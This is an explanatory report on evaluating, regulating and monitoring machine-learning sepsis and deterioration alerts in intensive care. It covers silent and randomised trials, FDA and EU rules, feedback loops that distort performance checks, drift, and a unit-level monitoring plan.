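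Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a neural network that warns nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. If a patient's data look unlike anything in the training data, the model labels the case indeterminate instead of raising an alarm. Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without responding. In more than half of cases, they answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

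The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated in the 705 days before the COMPOSER model went live with 1,152 treated in the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, so the researchers report a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved. The share of patients who received the full recommended sepsis care rose from 48% to 53%.

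More than half of the reduction in deaths comes from an estimate that deaths would have risen without the model. The observed death rate fell 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the model went live to 9.5%. The fall was statistically significant at one of the two hospitals but not at the other.

The number of sepsis patients also rose, from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. If the alerts led doctors to test and treat mild cases that they would previously have missed, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the alerts saved no one. The later patients had similar organ-failure scores and lactate levels, which is evidence against this explanation. The later period also fell mostly in winter, when more infections would be expected anyway. Boussina and colleagues had no control group from the same months to help separate these possibilities,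 because both departments switched on the model.

They also didn't study patients who had an alert but turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

A stronger non-randomised design uses control patients from the same period. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports a study of 2,740 adults in four units at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The software generated alerts for two groups of patients but sent them to care teams for only one. Patients whose teams received alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. Studying both groups at the same time avoids seasonal differences between them, but the units or their patients may have differed from the start.

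### Randomising which alerts staff can see

A randomised trial can hide predictions from clinicians in its control group, as a silent trial does for all patients. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) reports a trial that randomised 305 ICU patients in Malmö, Sweden, to sepsis alerts or standard care. The algorithm made predictions for everyone but showed them only in the alert group. The main aim was to measure the algorithm's accuracy, which the researchers could do in the control group without alerts changing the outcome.

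The same design makes it easier to detect a benefit, because alarms can help only the patients who have one, and including everyone else dilutes the result. Suppose the model raises an alarm for 20% of patients, and showing the alarms reduces deaths among these patients from 25% to 20%. If 5% of the other patients die in either group, the overall death rate falls from 9% to 8%, and a trial needs about 12,200 patients per group to detect the difference. If the researchers compare only patients with alarms, shown or hidden, they need about 1,090 per group, which takes about 5,450 admissions per group. This comparison is fair if it starts from each patient's first alarm, because the model can't have affected that patient's care before then.

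A larger trial, registered in Pittsburgh, is enrolling an estimated 3,000 ICU patients in two groups, one with revealed alerts and one with unrevealed alerts, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*. The model flags unusual decisions by clinicians, such as care that differs from what the patient's record would suggest. An ICU clinician who is not treating the patient reviews each alert and, if it seems relevant, contacts the treating team, who decide what to do.

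The reviewer should reduce false alarms, so the trial tests the model and the reviewer together. A hospital that sent the alerts straight to the bedside could not assume it would get the same result. The main question in the registration is how alerts affect clinicians' behaviour, so a positive result might not show whether the alerts help patients.

### Can low-risk tools skip the trial?

The case for skipping randomisation is strongest for a tool that only gives advice. A clinician makes the final decision, the usual response to an alarm is to look at the patient, and hospitals change monitor settings and staffing all the time without a trial. If the expected benefit is 0.6 lives per 1,000 admissions, no trial will be large enough to detect it. A trial also takes years, and the maker may replace the model before it ends. Patients in the control group go without a tool that may help them.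 On this view, a good silent trial followed by careful before-and-after monitoring is enough.

An alarm can do harm even if nobody follows it blindly. Weissman (2024), in *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions*, points out that alerts "allocate resources toward some patients and away from others". A nurse who is checking a false alarm is not with another patient. CONCERN, which displayed only a coloured icon, raised unplanned ICU transfers by a quarter, and in a full ICU each of those patients takes a bed that someone else might need. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* cites a kidney-injury alert that performed well on archived data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

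Monitoring outcomes instead of running a trial is also less reliable than it sounds. In San Diego, the estimated reduction in mortality was 1.9 percentage points with the statistical forecast but 0.8 without it, and the number of deaths per day did not fall. A hospital with less data and no research team would find it even harder to tell a small benefit from a small harm.

Randomising need not be expensive once a model is running, because the software can decide at random which units or patients have visible alerts, and the record already contains the outcomes. Ethics boards waived individual consent in both the San Francisco and the CONCERN trials, so researchers could include nearly everyone. A hospital that can't install a model everywhere at once can choose at random which units get it first, and no unit waits longer than it would have anyway.

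How much evidence an alarm needs should depend more on what staff do in response than on whether it is "only advice". If they check on the patient, a randomised comparison of workload, response times and unplanned transfers may be enough. If they give antibiotics or vasopressors or move the patient to the ICU, the trial should measure patient outcomes, including for patients whose alarms were false. A hospital too small to detect a change in deaths can still randomise which beds show the alarm, count the extra antibiotics and transfers, and pool its results with those of hospitals running the same version.

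## What approval and monitoring must be in place when the model goes live?

Before a hospital shows a model's alarms to clinicians, it needs the legal right to use the software and a plan for noticing when the predictions go wrong. Neither US nor EU law normally requires a trial showing that an alarm helps patients. Monitoring is difficult because clinicians who act on the predictions change the outcomes the hospital would use to check those predictions.

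### When the FDA regulates a prediction

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US medical device rules. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document reissued on 29 January, the agency explains how it applies the exemption. Software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a monitor or test instrument.
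2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a clinician's decision without issuing a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis of each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

Almost every ICU alarm fails at least one of these conditions. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples of devices include software that reads hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate from the record and alerts staff to deterioration. A sepsis alarm that used only diagnoses and single laboratory results might meet the first two conditions but would fail the others, because the FDA treats such an alarm as a specific diagnostic output and assumes that a clinician facing an urgent decision has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA also cites automation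 bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which includes failing to act because no alarm sounded.

How the FDA regulates software that predicts death depends partly on its intended use. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help plan the operation. Software that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide an immediate escalation of care is a device.

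The 2022 version of the guidance listed time-critical use as a separate reason for failing the third condition, and the 2026 version dropped it. Urgent tools are still not exempt, because they fail the fourth condition, and the FDA still counts software that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours as a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that many readers concluded otherwise.

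The guidance is not binding. When the FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool in 2024, hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency had not reviewed, according to MedTech Dive.

The guidance makes no exception for software a hospital writes for its own use. A separate FDA rule exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but a model run by a hospital's data team across several units does not clearly qualify. The hospital should settle its legal position in writing before launch.

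### What authorised tools had to show

The FDA (2024) authorised that first tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, on 2 April 2024. Its order also set the rules for later sepsis software. The maker must test the software on representative patients whose data were not used in development, and must justify both its definition of sepsis and its performance goals. It must report results by site and demographic group. It must also test how altered and missing inputs affect the score, and whether users interpret the score correctly. The maker must also have a written plan for monitoring performance after launch.

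These rules do not require a prospective study, a comparison with a simpler method or evidence that patients do better. Some manufacturers submit prospective evidence anyway.

| Tool | Intended patients | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU (emergency authorisation, 2020) | ICU | Not compared here | For respiratory failure, sensitivity 54% and positive predictive value 4.7% |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore (2024) | Emergency and hospital patients with a blood culture ordered | 746 patients | AUROC 0.81 |
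| eCARTv5 (2024) | Wards | 1,769,461 past hospital stays and 205,946 later ones | AUROC 0.835 and 0.828 for death or ICU transfer within 24 hours |
| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device (2026) | All adults in acute care, including ICUs | 7,732 past hospital stays | Sensitivity 79%, specificity 90%, positive predictive value 12% per alert |

Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, gives the tool's performance goal as an AUROC above 0.75 in *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024). The confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 0.86, so its lower bound narrowly cleared the goal. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that the researchers enrolled patients prospectively at five US institutions between 2017 and 2022. Innolitics reports that the maker also tested whether the tool's SHAP values were reproducible. Agreement was above 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for the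 ten most important inputs, but lower for temperature. The tool was not validated in ICUs, and it needs a blood culture order, so a clinician must already suspect infection.

eCARTv5 has the strongest prospective evidence of the four. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* (2024) describes how the maker tested it on past admissions at three health systems and then on new admissions at the same three. However, it is a ward tool, so one of the events it predicts is transfer to intensive care.

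CLEWICU is the only tool in the table made specifically for ICUs. About one in 21 of its respiratory failure alarms was correct, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). eCARTv5's maker later used CLEWICU as the legally marketed device for comparison with its own product.

#### A sepsis alert cleared for ICUs

The FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health device on 30 April 2026 through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, in this case the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The Bayesian Health device is for every adult in the hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, so it reached ICUs through comparison with a product that nobody had validated there.

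The study covered 7,732 stays, 233 of them with sepsis, at four hospitals. The company had set a goal that the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity would both exceed 80%. Specificity met the goal, but the interval for sensitivity was 74% to 85%. The FDA still cleared the device, based on the totality of its performance, according to the published summary.

Of 1,895 alerts, 221 came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Just under one in five hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. The study accepted alerts up to 24 hours after onset as correct, so these figures don't show whether the device warns staff before they suspect sepsis. The device's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can all reflect a suspicion of sepsis. The summary gives no separate result for ICUs.

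Press coverage made the evidence sound stronger. Medical Device Network reported that the company won clearance through a prospective study in which patients were 18% less likely to die if doctors responded promptly to alerts. The FDA's summary contains no results on deaths, and Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) classes the supporting study as retrospective. Comparing prompt with slow responses also has the weakness described earlier for TREWS, the system this device belongs to.

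Prospective testing was uncommon among older AI devices. AgileMD's *Why Real-World Testing Should be a Must for AI Early Warning Devices* (2024) describes a review of 521 FDA authorisations from 1995 to 2022 that found no validation data for 43% and only retrospective data for another 28%. AgileMD makes eCARTv5, which gives it a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but the Bayesian Health clearance supports its case for real-world testing.

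### The European Union's two sets of rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An ICU alarm could plausibly fall into any of these classes, depending on how staff use it. Devices in all three classes need a certificate from an independent assessor (a notified body).

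The maker must supply a clinical evaluation and justify how much evidence the device needs. Clinical investigations in patients are required only for class III and implanted devices, with exceptions. For other software, tests on existing records can be enough, so prospective evidence is usually optional in the EU too. After launch, the maker must update its safety report at least yearly for classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa.

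A hospital may build and use its own device without a certificate if it has a quality management system, keeps the device within the same legal entity, publishes a declaration about it, and reviews experience from its use. The device must also meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, so a lower price alone is not enough reason to build a sepsis model.

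The AI Act will also require risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy for AI medical devices that need a notified body, which it classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* confirms that the 2028 date applies to medical devices.

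The list of duties may also shrink. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* describes a new power for the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where medical device laws already contain similar ones. Hospital-built models seem to fall outside the high-risk category, because a device is high-risk only if it needs an outside assessor. This is an interpretation of the text, so a hospital should check it with its regulator.

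### Predictions that change their own outcomes

ICU predictions are hard to check after launch because clinicians respond to them, and their response becomes part of the data. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* with a comparison from a book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A forecast of rain does not affect the weather, but a forecast that oil prices will rise can make people buy oil and push the price up.

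A pessimistic forecast is dangerous when it leads staff to withhold or withdraw care. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% risk of death, and doctors end life support for all of them. All 100 die, including the ten who would have lived, so the model appears to have underestimated their risk.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When the developers retrain the model on the new data, it predicts 0% survival for similar patients. Even if ECMO has since improved, the hospital can't find out, because it no longer uses the machine for these patients.

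In the opposite case, the alert works. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% predicted risk of septic shock, and 40 of them would develop it without the alert. Staff respond to the alert with early treatment that halves the risk, so only 20 develop it. The prediction was right and the alert prevented 20 cases, but in the monitoring report the model will appear to overstate risk twofold.

The AUROC can be just as misleading. The table adds 100 lower-risk patients, whose care stays the same, to each example. In the first example, ECMO is assumed to have been saving seven of the nine survivors.

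| | Events in 100 high-risk patients | Events in 100 lower-risk patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding ECMO: before | 91 deaths | 40 deaths | 0.78 |
| Withholding ECMO: after | 98 deaths | 40 deaths | 0.84 |
| Septic shock alert: before | 40 cases | 10 cases | 0.70 |
| Septic shock alert: after | 20 cases | 10 cases | 0.60 |

The AUROC rises when the model causes seven deaths and falls when it prevents 20 cases of shock. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically when a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk after launch. It also finds that worse ranking may be a sign that the model is helping.

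Routine recalibration can then undo the benefit. If the hospital corrects the intercept using the 100 patients with alerts, a predicted risk of 40% becomes 20%, and 50% becomes 27%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, patients whose originally predicted risk was between 30% and 53% stop getting alerts. Staff no longer treat them early, and the 40 cases return. At the next review the model appears to understate the risk by half, so the hospital raises the predictions again. Patients lose the benefit in every other period, although each correction looks reasonable by itself.

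### Keeping the records usable

The cheapest remedy is to record what staff did after each alert, including when someone opened it, whether they agreed, and which treatment they gave and when. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts kidney injury and recommends treatment. If staff consistently followed the advice and the predicted injuries didn't happen, the model's apparent errors may mean that the treatment prevented the injuries. If staff ignored most of the alerts, the same errors mean the model is wrong.

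A log of actions can't always show whether alerts prevented events or the model overestimated risk, because staff choose whom to treat. Randomly hiding a small share of alerts avoids this problem. Suppose a unit has 1,000 alerts a year at a predicted risk of 40%, and the software hides 100 of them at random. If 40 of the 100 patients with hidden alerts have the event (95% interval 31% to 50%) and 180 of the 900 with visible alerts do (18% to 23%), the model is still well calibrated and the alerts still work, so recalibrating the model would be a mistake.

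Learning this would mean allowing about 20 events that a visible alert would have prevented. An ethics board could accept that while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but probably not after a trial has shown that they do. The hospital could then hide only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would have no check on the predictions for its sickest patients.

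#### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Another remedy is to include treatment in the model, so that it estimates a patient's risk under a specified treatment plan. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. In the septic shock example, the software would show a risk of 40% without early treatment and 20% with it. Retraining after a successful launch would not lower the 40% estimate, because the model would attribute the drop in events to the treatment.

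Giving more weight to untreated patients is one way to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records. Suppose 100 patients with alerts each have a 40% risk of shock without treatment. Staff treat 80 of them, which halves their risk, so 16 develop shock. Eight of the 20 untreated patients also develop it. Simple recalibration would set the risk at 24%, the overall rate. The weighted method counts each untreated patient five times, because each had a one-in-five chance of going untreated. That gives 40 events per 100 patients, the correct untreated risk.

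This method works only if the untreated patients were no healthier than the treated ones, after adjustment for everything in the record. If the nurses skipped treatment for 20 patients who looked well, perhaps only three would develop shock, and the method would underestimate the untreated risk as 15%. Data from a randomised trial avoid this error, so Balcarcel and colleagues prefer them. The method also needs more detailed data and more computing than an ordinary prediction model, and few ICUs have tried it at the bedside.

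#### Retraining only under a written plan

Frequent retraining keeps a model current but also creates more chances for a feedback loop. Balcarcel and colleagues found little guidance on how to update models safely, and they note that the TRIPOD+AI reporting items do not include how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance.

Before launch, the hospital or manufacturer should decide what will trigger retraining, which patients' data will be used, and how retraining will account for the treatment those patients received. The plan should also state who approves a new version and which tests it must pass. At a minimum, the new version should run silently alongside the old one on the same new patients, with both set to raise the same number of alarms.

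For commercial tools, the law limits these choices. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the maker may introduce later without a new application. FDA (2026) records show no such plan for the Bayesian Health device. Its maker must judge whether each change needs a new submission, and review, approve and document every design change either way. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the maker described in its original assessment.

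### Drift without a feedback loop

Models also go out of date for reasons unrelated to alerts, a process called drift that can be slow or sudden. For eCARTv5, the AUROC for death or ICU transfer was 0.835 on admissions from 2009 to 2023 and 0.828 on admissions from 2023 to 2024 at the same three health systems. For death alone, it fell from 0.923 to 0.913. These changes are small, but the AUROC is not sensitive to errors in the size of the predicted risks.

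On archived data, the AUROC of the Michigan model for *Clostridioides difficile* infection hardly changed from one year to the next, but the model's Brier score worsened. Staff never saw the model's predictions, so their reactions could not have caused the change. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the worsening.

The same hospital saw a much more abrupt failure in April 2020, when the first wave of COVID-19 changed its patient population so much that its sepsis model raised many spurious alerts. The hospital switched the model off (Finlayson et al., New England Journal of Medicine, 2021).

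Sudden changes in treatment are especially hard for machine-learning models to handle. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a drug safety warning. Programmers can update a rule-based system the same day, but a learned model has no data on patients treated under the new advice. Until enough data exist, the only safe choice may be to suspend the model.

### A monitoring plan for one unit

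The 20-bed ICU from the silent trial calculations has about seven predictable sepsis cases a month, so it would need more than a year to collect the usual minimum of 100. Waiting for the AUROC to fall is therefore too slow to protect patients. Input faults and unusual alarm counts show up within days, so the monitoring plan should check these most often.

The limits below are examples for a unit whose model raised an average of eight alarms a day in the silent trial and which now hides a random 10% of its alarms.

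| Measure | Interval | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions delivered on time | Every hour, automatically | Below 98% over a day | Switch to the fallback and repair the connection |
| Typical value and missing share of each main input | Daily | Outside the range seen in the silent trial | Check units, laboratory methods and data feeds; pause if the error reaches the risk score |
| Number of alarms | Weekly | Fewer than 34 or more than 78 | Investigate within two working days; pause if the cause is a fault |
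| Share of alarms opened, and treatment given | Monthly | Fewer than half opened | Talk to staff, then change the screen or the threshold |
| Positive predictive value of hidden alarms | Every three months | Upper end of the interval below 20% | Pause and review the model |
| Calibration and AUROC, by patient group | Yearly, pooled with similar units | Set in advance with a statistician | Recalibrate or retrain under the written plan |
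| Serious harm linked to an alarm or a missed one | Whenever it occurs | One case | Pause until an independent clinician has reviewed it |

The weekly limits come from the usual variation in counts. Eight alarms a day make 56 a week. The square root of 56 is about 7.5, and three times that above and below 56 gives limits of 34 and 78. Alarms often come in runs from the same patient, so real counts vary more, and the unit should compare these limits with the weekly counts from its silent trial. Three months would supply about 72 hidden alarms, and the 20% limit would be breached if seven or fewer of them were followed by sepsis.

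The list of reasons to pause the model excludes a drop in the AUROC or in the positive predictive value of visible alarms, because either drop could mean that the alerts are preventing sepsis. Neither is grounds for switching the model off until the unit has reviewed the hidden alarms and the treatment records.

One named person should own the plan, preferably a senior intensive care doctor, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The owner must be able to switch the model off without waiting for a committee or the manufacturer. If the hospital buys the software, its contract should require the supplier to announce every update in advance. Otherwise the owner may be monitoring a different model from the one the hospital tested. In the EU, the AI Act will require hospitals that use high-risk AI to monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months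 and report serious incidents.

Version control requires the log to record, for every alarm, which versions of the model, data-preparation code, threshold and rule for muting repeats were in use. A change to any of these can alter the number of alarms, and a team that can't tell when it happened may mistake an update for a change in its patients. The previous version should stay available so that the unit can return to it the same day.

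When the model is paused, the unit falls back on whatever it used before to find these patients, such as a rule-based score or scheduled checks by nurses. Staff have to keep practising this fallback, because a nurse who has relied on an alarm for a year may take silence to mean that the patient is safe. During a pause, the screen should display that the model is off, and the charge nurse should announce it at each handover. Switching the model off for one planned shift every few months would show whether the unit can still manage without the alarm.
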